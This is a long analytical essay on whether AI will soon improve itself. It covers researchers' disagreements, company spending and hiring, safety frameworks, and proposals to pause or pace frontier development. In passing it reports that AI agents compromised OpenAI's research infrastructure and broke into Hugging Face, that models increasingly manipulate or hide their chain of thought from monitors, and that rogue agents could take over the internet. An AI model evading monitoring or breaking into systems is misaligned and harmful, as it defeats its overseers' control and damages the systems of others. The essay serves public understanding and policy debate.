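*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, describes two researchers who are also exceptions to the usual split between companies and universities. Zitong Yang wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI and then took a job at OpenAI, although he was unsure that AI would ever improve itself without people. He said that people still choose which part of the code to improve, and that models are poor at judging their own results. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, gave self-improving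 AI a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within five. He also has a financial interest in the answer, as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

### What each workplace encourages

All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work. Some said leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to think about it. One said even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join in these discussions.

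These discussions probably make company researchers' views better considered, since people have had to defend them. They may also make the views less independent. People agree more easily with an idea that senior managers take seriously, and participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did. Sceptical participants added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

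Academic culture, by contrast, encourages scepticism. One professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Peer review makes published research more reliable by forcing authors to support their claims, but it helps less with forecasts because reviewers can't test an event that hasn't happened. If academics would doubt any dramatic forecast, their doubt about the singularity is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it.

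Fear of ridicule is a worse influence. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought they might fear losing funding. These fears can hide what academics believe and discourage them from studying the question. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it.

If that is true, some of the disagreement is between people who have considered the arguments and people who haven't. Researchers could test this by showing academics the arguments on both sides and seeing whether they change their minds. Field tried something similar with AI safety arguments in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts.

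### Old promises and recent surprises

Academics also remember decades of failed promises about AI. Good himself thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. This history is a sound reason to start with a low probability, but it shouldn't outweigh everything that has happened since.

The recent record favours the believers. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. He adds that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the next five years of AI has proved surprisingly accurate.

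The old promises were mostly about machines that could match people's general abilities, while many of the recent surprises involved tasks with clear answers. Neither record shows directly whether AI will learn to choose good research problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal article on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, says that researchers' familiarity with AI puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but cautions that their expertise is in AI research. Neither company researchers nor academics can claim special skill at forecasting.

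Company researchers therefore deserve more weight on how much AI research is already automated, provided that others can check their figures, but little extra weight on whether the process will sustain itself. Academics have less at stake in that second question, but their independence is only valuable if they have studied it.

### Silicon Valley, Europe and China

Field and colleagues also heard that belief in an intelligence explosion is much more common in Silicon Valley than in Europe or China. A professor from China reported raising the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where people dismissed it. The professor called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. Participants familiar with Germany and the United Kingdom reported similar doubts there.

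Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative. The comparisons rest on a few people's impressions, and reactions on social media show little about what AI researchers think. There are also clear counterexamples. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 paper in which scientists in China propose five levels of self-improving AI, leading towards "the last AI built by humans". They hope self-improvement will reduce the cost of developing models, so a practical interest in saving money is compatible with an interest in RSI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who works in Saudi Arabia, has studied self-improving machines for more than thirty years and expects them to overcome the remaining barriers.

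Better evidence may not exist yet. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* still proposed surveying American and Chinese experts on AI risks, and predicted contradictory answers and no clear majority.

### Has academic opinion moved?

The subject has become more respectable since the interviews. The ICML conference included a workshop on recursive self-improvement in its 2026 programme. In November, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote that the idea had been abstract and futuristic until recently, but the abilities of today's AI make it seem plausible. Even so, he argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely results.

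The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent sign of a change. Its 22 authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They say AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. But they say the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to start one, and the evidence on several possible bottlenecks is mixed or missing.

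A paper with such well-known authors makes it harder to dismiss the subject as a fringe concern. It doesn't show that the typical academic has changed position, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign. The signatories also weren't all recent converts. Hinton has warned about AI's dangers for years (Olson, 2026, *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*).

The interviews offer a better way to look for change, because 22 of the participants discussed what evidence would alter their views or what milestones to watch for. Some of those milestones are now much closer:

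- A company researcher was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours. By April 2026, METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more.
- A non-profit researcher wanted to see AI train a modest-sized language model by itself. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did the last stage of this for Luna, on loose instructions from people.
- A researcher at a large technology company wanted models to get better at judging research ideas in unfamiliar fields. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work, though not necessarily in unfamiliar fields.
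- The Stanford PhD student wanted AI to propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a large model. When Epoch AI asked for a new post-training method in 2026, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

Field and colleagues could learn more about why researchers disagree by interviewing the same 25 people again. If the doubters have changed their views as their milestones came closer, they were responding to evidence. If they have only chosen harder milestones, culture probably explains more of the disagreement. The same test would work for believers whose predictions failed.

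## How does the expectation change what companies fund, build and hire for?

AI companies have to set budgets and hire staff while researchers still disagree about an intelligence explosion. Many of their decisions are public. Most of these are consistent with the belief that self-improving AI is near, but many also have an ordinary commercial explanation.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). By March 2026, the company was calling a fully automated researcher its "North Star" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything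 into building a fully automated researcher*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as AI that can do clearly specified research jobs "under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher planned for 2028 would work under human supervision to advance AI methods and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

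Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, decided what would count as reaching it and measured the result itself. The definition also gives no success rate, so a system that finished only one multi-day task in ten would meet it. OpenAI's data suggest that its agents still need a lot of help. In the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", but in March Heaven had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern. The goal for 2028 has no success rate either, so OpenAI could declare it met even if the system needed correcting every day.

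The goals are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of its progress. An AI company that puts an automated researcher first must mainly want faster progress, because saving on salaries can't explain the choice. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Even if each cost $1 million a year, its annual payroll would be less than the $5.6 billion it spent on computing in the second quarter alone.

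However, faster progress is valuable even without an explosion. OpenAI also hopes that automated research will make AI cheaper and help with alignment, and it says these benefits do not mean that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Its goals depend on the first section's claim that AI will do most of the research, and probably on the claim that progress will speed up as a result, but not on the claim that the speed-up will sustain itself.

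Anthropic seems to have similar priorities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. He concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. As Cotra notes, Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. That threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace. A company could reasonably fear a rival that moved twice as fast, even if the rival never got any faster.

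### Start-ups founded on self-improvement

Investors have also funded new companies that aim to automate AI research or chip design. The Information reported the sums for three of them in June 2026, and a fourth, Discovery Loop, followed in August.

| Company | Stated plan | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | Use AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs" | $650 million |
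| Ricursive | Make AI tools for designing AI chips | $300 million |
| Inherent | Pursue recursive self-improvement | $50 million |
| Discovery Loop | Automate research in machine learning, science and engineering | Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding, and Google also invested |

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues. Their system is meant to propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the process thousands of times. Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*. Self-improvement is both a long-term hope and the starting point for Discovery Loop, which plans to use the system on its own AI designs first, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

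These companies depend on the singularity hypothesis to different degrees. Ricursive could sell its tools to chip designers even if AI never improved itself, and Discovery Loop could find customers in ordinary science and engineering. Recursive Superintelligence depends on the hypothesis more. The three known sums add up to $1 billion, which Anthropic spent on computing about every 16 days in the second quarter of 2026. A start-up with that little money can't win by buying more chips, so it has to hope that AI will find methods good enough to make up for having fewer. This is close to the idea behind a software-only explosion.

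Investors can fund a start-up working on self-improving AI without thinking it is likely to succeed. If success would make their stake worth a hundred times what they paid, even a 2% chance of it would double their money on average. They might also expect a larger company to buy the start-up for its staff. The funding therefore shows that investors take self-improvement seriously as a possibility, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

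Some of the money and attention may follow fashion. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes companies taking advantage of the interest in Anthropic's June essay. Japan's Sakana AI, for example, launched an RSI Lab. The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large early funding rounds had gone to start-ups "focused on this trend".

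### Why three well-known researchers moved

On 5 August 2026, Google announced Dean's departure and a new role for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Axios called the upheaval "the clearest institutional evidence yet" that the people building AI see something extraordinary coming. The researchers' stated reasons only partly support that claim.

Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), he told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

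Google had ordinary reasons for a change too. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees had publicly resigned over a deal with the Pentagon. A belief that AGI is close doesn't clearly explain the change, since it could equally be a reason to stay in charge of the team building it.

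Dean, who had worked at Google for 27 years, told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company has more room to make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. That reason for leaving Google isn't evidence that an intelligence explosion is near. His choice of project is more informative, because he could have started almost any kind of company and chose one that automates research.

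In late July, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had founded with OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. She wrote that constant stress had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" and that she wanted more predictable work with a narrower scope. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

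Moves like hers are common. By May, 13 of the 42 founding members of Thinking Machines had left, while Meta and OpenAI were offering huge pay packages. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as hiring from "the same small pool of researchers". Personal motives are hard to establish in such a market, but outsiders can see what work the new employer wants done. OpenAI hired a prominent researcher to work on self-improvement. Google invested in a company that will pursue it, although it may also have wanted to stay close to four valuable people who were leaving anyway.

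### Why a lead might be worth more than profit

Suppose a company's leaders expect AI to take over its research within two years and progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Their plans would probably change in three steps:

1. They would concentrate on coding agents. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, so a better agent helps the company to build the next one. Customers will pay for the same agent, and their money buys more chips.
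2. They would keep more computing power for research. An hour of chip time sold to a customer brings in money once. An hour that helps to finish a better model sooner also speeds up the work on the model after that.
3. They would accept lower profits, or losses, to stay ahead, because they would expect a small lead to grow into a large one.

The third step depends on the returns to research, r. In the worked example from the second section, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If two companies are on that path and one is three months ahead, the table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than its rival's.

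| r | Leader's advantage at the start | Advantage once its software has doubled in efficiency ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | 1.07 times |

If a rival is always three months behind, the gap in efficiency widens when progress accelerates (r above 1), because the leader achieves more and more in those three months. When progress slows (r below 1), the gap almost disappears. A company that believes r is above 1 therefore has much more reason to give up profit for an early lead than one that believes r is below 1.

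The example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But researchers change employers and take ideas with them, as the departures from Google and Thinking Machines show. A company would then have to spend more to keep the same advantage, or work harder to protect its secrets.

### How much demand explains

Coding agents would be a good investment even if self-improvement never happened. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use of them among the company's employees rose 56-fold in research, but also 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. OpenAI's lawyers don't develop models, so they presumably use the agents for help with ordinary work.

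OpenAI's finance chief makes a conventional case for the company's spending. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) writes that the company judges each investment by the demand it can serve, how soon it becomes productive and whether the returns justify the cost. OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. Even AI that improves AI can pay for itself quickly, whether or not one improvement leads to another. GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs OpenAI's models for customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%.

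In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning $2.08 per dollar, and its quarterly revenue was $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had risen in value. The loss from operations was only $693 million, and Nolan reports that the business generated $3.9 billion in cash. Anthropic was therefore giving up little current profit for the sake of a lead, whatever its leaders believed about the future.

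In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, but the research firm Sacra estimates that this was only 1.72 times its computing costs, which implies that those costs rose by about 75%. Anthropic blamed the increase mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Paying extra to get chips immediately suggests urgency, but that urgency could have come from impatient customers or a research race.

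The long-term contracts are a much larger commitment. By June 2026, Anthropic had agreements for more than ten gigawatts of new computing capacity, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Its finance chief said the funding it had just raised would help meet "historic demand" and keep the company at the research frontier. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that even if it never uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

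These sums are far beyond what Anthropic earns today, but it wouldn't need an intelligence explosion to pay them. Suppose the $630 billion were spread evenly over five years, or $126 billion a year. To keep revenue at 1.72 times the cost of computing, Anthropic would need about $217 billion a year, a little more than three times its third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would reach that level in less than a year. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and a sharp slowdown would leave the company paying for chips it couldn't afford. The contracts are therefore a risky bet on sales, but other fast-growing businesses have made similar bets.

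Demand and belief are partly linked, because customers buy more as the models improve. Anyone who forecasts rapidly rising sales therefore assumes that AI will keep getting better, though perhaps only at a steady pace.

### Choices that depend on the belief

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a company would make the same decision under different expectations about AI research.

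| Decision | If progress continues at its usual pace | If AI soon does most AI research | If progress then keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling coding agents | Profitable | Profitable | Profitable, and helps the company's own research |
| Signing $630 billion of computing contracts | A bet on fast sales growth | The same bet with better odds | Less risky, because research could use any spare chips |
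| Making an automated researcher the main goal | Hard to justify | Sensible | Sensible |
| Trying to build superintelligence with $650 million | Very hard to justify | A long shot | Sensible if the start-up has better methods |
| Turning away profitable customers to do more research | Sensible on a small scale | Sensible on a larger scale | Sensible on a very large scale |

Turning away customers would be the clearest sign that a company expects an acceleration, but there is little public evidence on whether any company does this. The best clues come from OpenAI's use of its own products. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By November, the median was $2,400 and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

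At list price, $2,400 of AI use a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. If a researcher costs OpenAI $1 million a year, AI would have to make that person 60% more productive to justify that price in salary terms. When asked about trading away staff, OpenAI's researchers gave answers that implied a gain of only about 30%, though that was compared with an older model. Either OpenAI values faster progress well above what it pays its researchers, or the AI costs it much less than the list price. The list price is the right measure only if OpenAI could have sold the same computing to someone else.

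In August, OpenAI's researchers quickly found other research uses for most of the chips freed when new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable model at the time. The following week, the computing assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, while computing for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concludes that restricted computing "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". But the figures cover only one week and exclude the computing that serves customers, so they can't show whether research took priority over sales.

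Anthropic's published ratio has a similar limitation because it combines computing used to serve customers with computing used for research. Separate figures would show whether the company gives research a growing share while customers are waiting. Its cash is weaker evidence. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A company certain that the next year or two would decide the race might spend that money faster, but Anthropic may not be able to find enough chips to buy, and its contracts will eventually require far more than it has.

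## How does the expectation affect secrecy, safety rules and calls for a pause?

A person who expects AI to improve itself soon might want a careful company to build such AI first, or might want every company to slow down. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now argue for some of each. Both companies are trying to automate AI research, and since the summer of 2026 both have called for limits on how fast anyone does so.

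### The case for speed and the case for delay

One argument for speed is that if a careful developer holds back, a less careful one may automate AI research first, and a small lead could then grow into a large one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies this to countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Another argument is that delay harms people who need new treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

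Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, considers defence the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly. AI agents will soon be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and some people will use them to do harm. Defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Pachocki adds that safety has usually advanced together with capability, so a company that stopped improving its models might also find fewer ways to make them safe.

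The case for delay is that people need time to correct mistakes. A company might take three months to find and fix a fault in how its models behave. If progress were ten times faster than it has been recently, models would advance in those three months as much as they now do in two and a half years, and the fix might not work on the new ones. If AI were also designing those models, the faults could build up. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

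Pachocki reports that one of OpenAI's main tools for noticing such faults, reading a model's chain of thought, is getting weaker. The chain of thought is the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad intention. But models now mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

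He therefore wants companies to steer automated research towards safety and to slow down when they lack confidence in it. OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly speeding up AI research is right for the field as a whole. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

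Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument about defence circular, because its remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The criticism is fair if companies immediately use every new model to build its successor. But a company could use a new model to repair software without using it to build the next one. The need for defence is a much stronger reason to have strong models than to let them improve themselves at full speed.

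### Keeping the best models inside

A company that expects AI models capable of doing AI research to determine who wins the AI race has a reason not to sell them. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep such models for themselves, though the need for revenue gives companies a reason to sell them.

Secrecy can also have a safety motive. A company that publishes a faster way to do AI research helps all its rivals, including the careless ones. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's report. But the same secrecy stops governments from seeing how close a company is to automating its research. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how companies that warn about self-improving AI are working to build it. *TIME* called the report a rare look at that work.

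Companies also have options between full secrecy and general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software, and the model found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 but limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic's approach in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a company that wants to slow down RSI should do the opposite and promise not to use the best model for frontier research, while letting everyone else use it. Howard thinks this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but it probably wouldn't, because a close rival could use the leader's model to overtake the leader. His stronger point is that a company that allows only itself to use the best model for AI research keeps the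 advantage most likely to widen its lead. Howard himself wants to open RSI up to as many people as possible, not slow it down.

Two proposals would let outsiders see more without making the methods public. OpenAI thinks companies should have to publicly track their progress towards RSI. This would help governments most if every company had to report the same measures, since each now chooses its own. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this in September, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators could inspect secret work, but the public would still have to trust their findings.

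### Rules that depend on a threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI used its version, the Preparedness Framework, on 7 August. Early evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, so the company moved work on the model into more secure research environments.

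Automated AI research is harder to fit into such a policy because no single test shows when it has become dangerous. In May 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic had handled this problem. In a February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

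METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The lack of public reports is useful evidence only if many people have tried a model, so it would not help in assessing one that a company kept to itself. Automated AI research is most likely to appear first in such an unreleased model.

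METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for how AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. A threshold based on the pace of progress, like the doubling that Anthropic now uses, would cover that case. But METR's wide range of estimates for October shows how hard it is to tell when a company has reached such a threshold.

Pachocki wants governments to turn the companies' frameworks into mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Companies would no longer judge their own compliance. But an auditor would face the same measurement problem, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have good reason to dispute a close result.

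### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Most of the computing it used for experiments on Astra-class models between then and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new security measures.

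The pause shows that a frontier company can interrupt important work when it finds a specific fault, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for months because of a danger it had only predicted. Other research continued, and OpenAI began releasing Astra around the start of September. OpenAI's researchers also found other uses for most of the chips freed by the August restrictions on Astra, so a rule that restricts one model may do little to slow a company's research unless it also covers the freed chips.

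OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It promises to slow or stop work on any system it can't make safe enough. The company itself would decide whether a system was safe enough.

### Pausing together

In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wants several companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

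A pause would be hard to verify. Anthropic points out that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. Training also uses chips and data centres that have many ordinary purposes, and anyone who secretly kept training could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but they took decades to develop the methods and the trust.

A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because another company would take the lead and governments and the public would be no closer to deciding what to do. This is a good argument if rivals are close behind and would carry on regardless, but it overlooks that one company's example might persuade others.

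On September 12, Amodei published his call to slow the pace at which companies improve their models. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. In this small test, one company's step did lead another to act, though giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research.

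Amodei described three possible agreements with rival governments. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would commit governments to testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

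That is plausible if everyone slows down together. If only one side does, and progress is accelerating, the harm could be very large. The agreement would therefore depend on checking compliance, and Anthropic explains in its own essay why missiles are easier to check than training runs.

Others want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would give researchers and governments more time, but both countries would have to trust the checks throughout.

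### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out what he wants the law to require. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Under the speed limit, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

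A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. The table shows how much longer each new model would take to build if all work on it had to stop during the wait.

| Time to build the next model without a wait | With 14 days added | With 90 days added |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |
| 10 days | 24 days (2.4 times as long) | 100 days (10 times as long) |

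People and older models could keep working during the wait, so the actual delays would be shorter. The rule would still have little effect at today's speeds and a large effect in an intelligence explosion, when society would most need the time. It would also set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth. Progress could still be extremely fast, because a year fits 26 rounds of 14 days, compared with four of 90 days.

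The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and "a first small step". For now, its six-week training delay probably makes more difference than the 14 days.

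Any such law would also have to define research that improves capabilities, which is difficult because some of that research also improves safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, was a major advance in alignment, but Pachocki describes it in his essay as closely tied to general progress in AI. A company could honestly classify such a project as either safety or capability work, and it would have an incentive to choose whichever label let it start sooner.

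### Planning for an explosion that may not come

In a warning published on 28 September, Chan and colleagues call for preparation more than for an immediate pause. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of the best human researchers. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances would take weeks. Olson reports that they also consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, for many of the reasons critics give.

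They want governments to see how far companies have automated AI research and to be able to pause or slow it if necessary. They also suggest mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among the authors, so he is asking for governments to be able to pause or slow the kind of work his own company has made its main goal.

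Smith suggests that an intelligence explosion may be the wrong focus for AI safety policy. He has become increasingly sceptical of the debate about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether slowing AI down could prevent an explosion.

Recent events lend his objection some support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while people were still directing the company's research. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's most specific warning in September, which was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei based that timeline on how fast AI is advancing, but such an attack would need only more capable agents, not a self-sustaining loop. A government that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion could miss dangers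 like these.

Many of the proposed rules, such as incident reports, outside evaluators and tests before release, would help against hacking or biological weapons even if progress levelled off next year. The case for a 90-day waiting period depends much more on belief in a singularity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern in Anthropic's June warning and expected AI simply to keep progressing. If he is right, the wait would mostly delay useful technology.

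The best reason to plan for an explosion anyway is that governments usually write rules after they have seen the harm, and an explosion might not leave them time to do that. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a law that took a year to pass would arrive after ten years' worth of advances. Working now on ways to verify a pause would cost far less than pausing, and could be worthwhile even for a government that thinks an explosion is unlikely.

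## Are the companies' claims sincere, or do they serve to raise money and influence?

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that AI may soon improve itself, and both benefit when people believe these warnings. Some critics therefore see them as a sales pitch.

### The charge

A company that says its AI may soon build its own successor gives investors a reason to pay more for its shares and ambitious researchers a reason to join. The claim also makes rivals seem behind, and it may draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now.

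After reading Anthropic's June essay, an analyst in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* described a "flywheel of marketing and FOMO that leads to an IPO". FOMO is the fear of missing out, and an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks Anthropic sells researchers "the creation of a machine god" along with a reputation for caring about the dangers. Even the call for a pause could be self-serving, since a market leader would benefit if its competitors stopped.

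Techzine argues that the companies are speeding towards danger if their fears are well founded, and that otherwise the fears mostly serve as advertising for the technology's power, just before the public can buy shares.

The sums involved could tempt companies to exaggerate. Salvaggio reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, persuading investors to pay 1% more would make the owners $14 billion richer.

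### Critics with other complaints

Salvaggio published his essay two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and he calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. But he mainly questions the companies' evidence rather than their honesty. He accepts that higher benchmark scores reflect real skill, but doubts they show progress in the other abilities self-improvement needs. AI agents in a closed loop tend to settle on the same ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own speaker.

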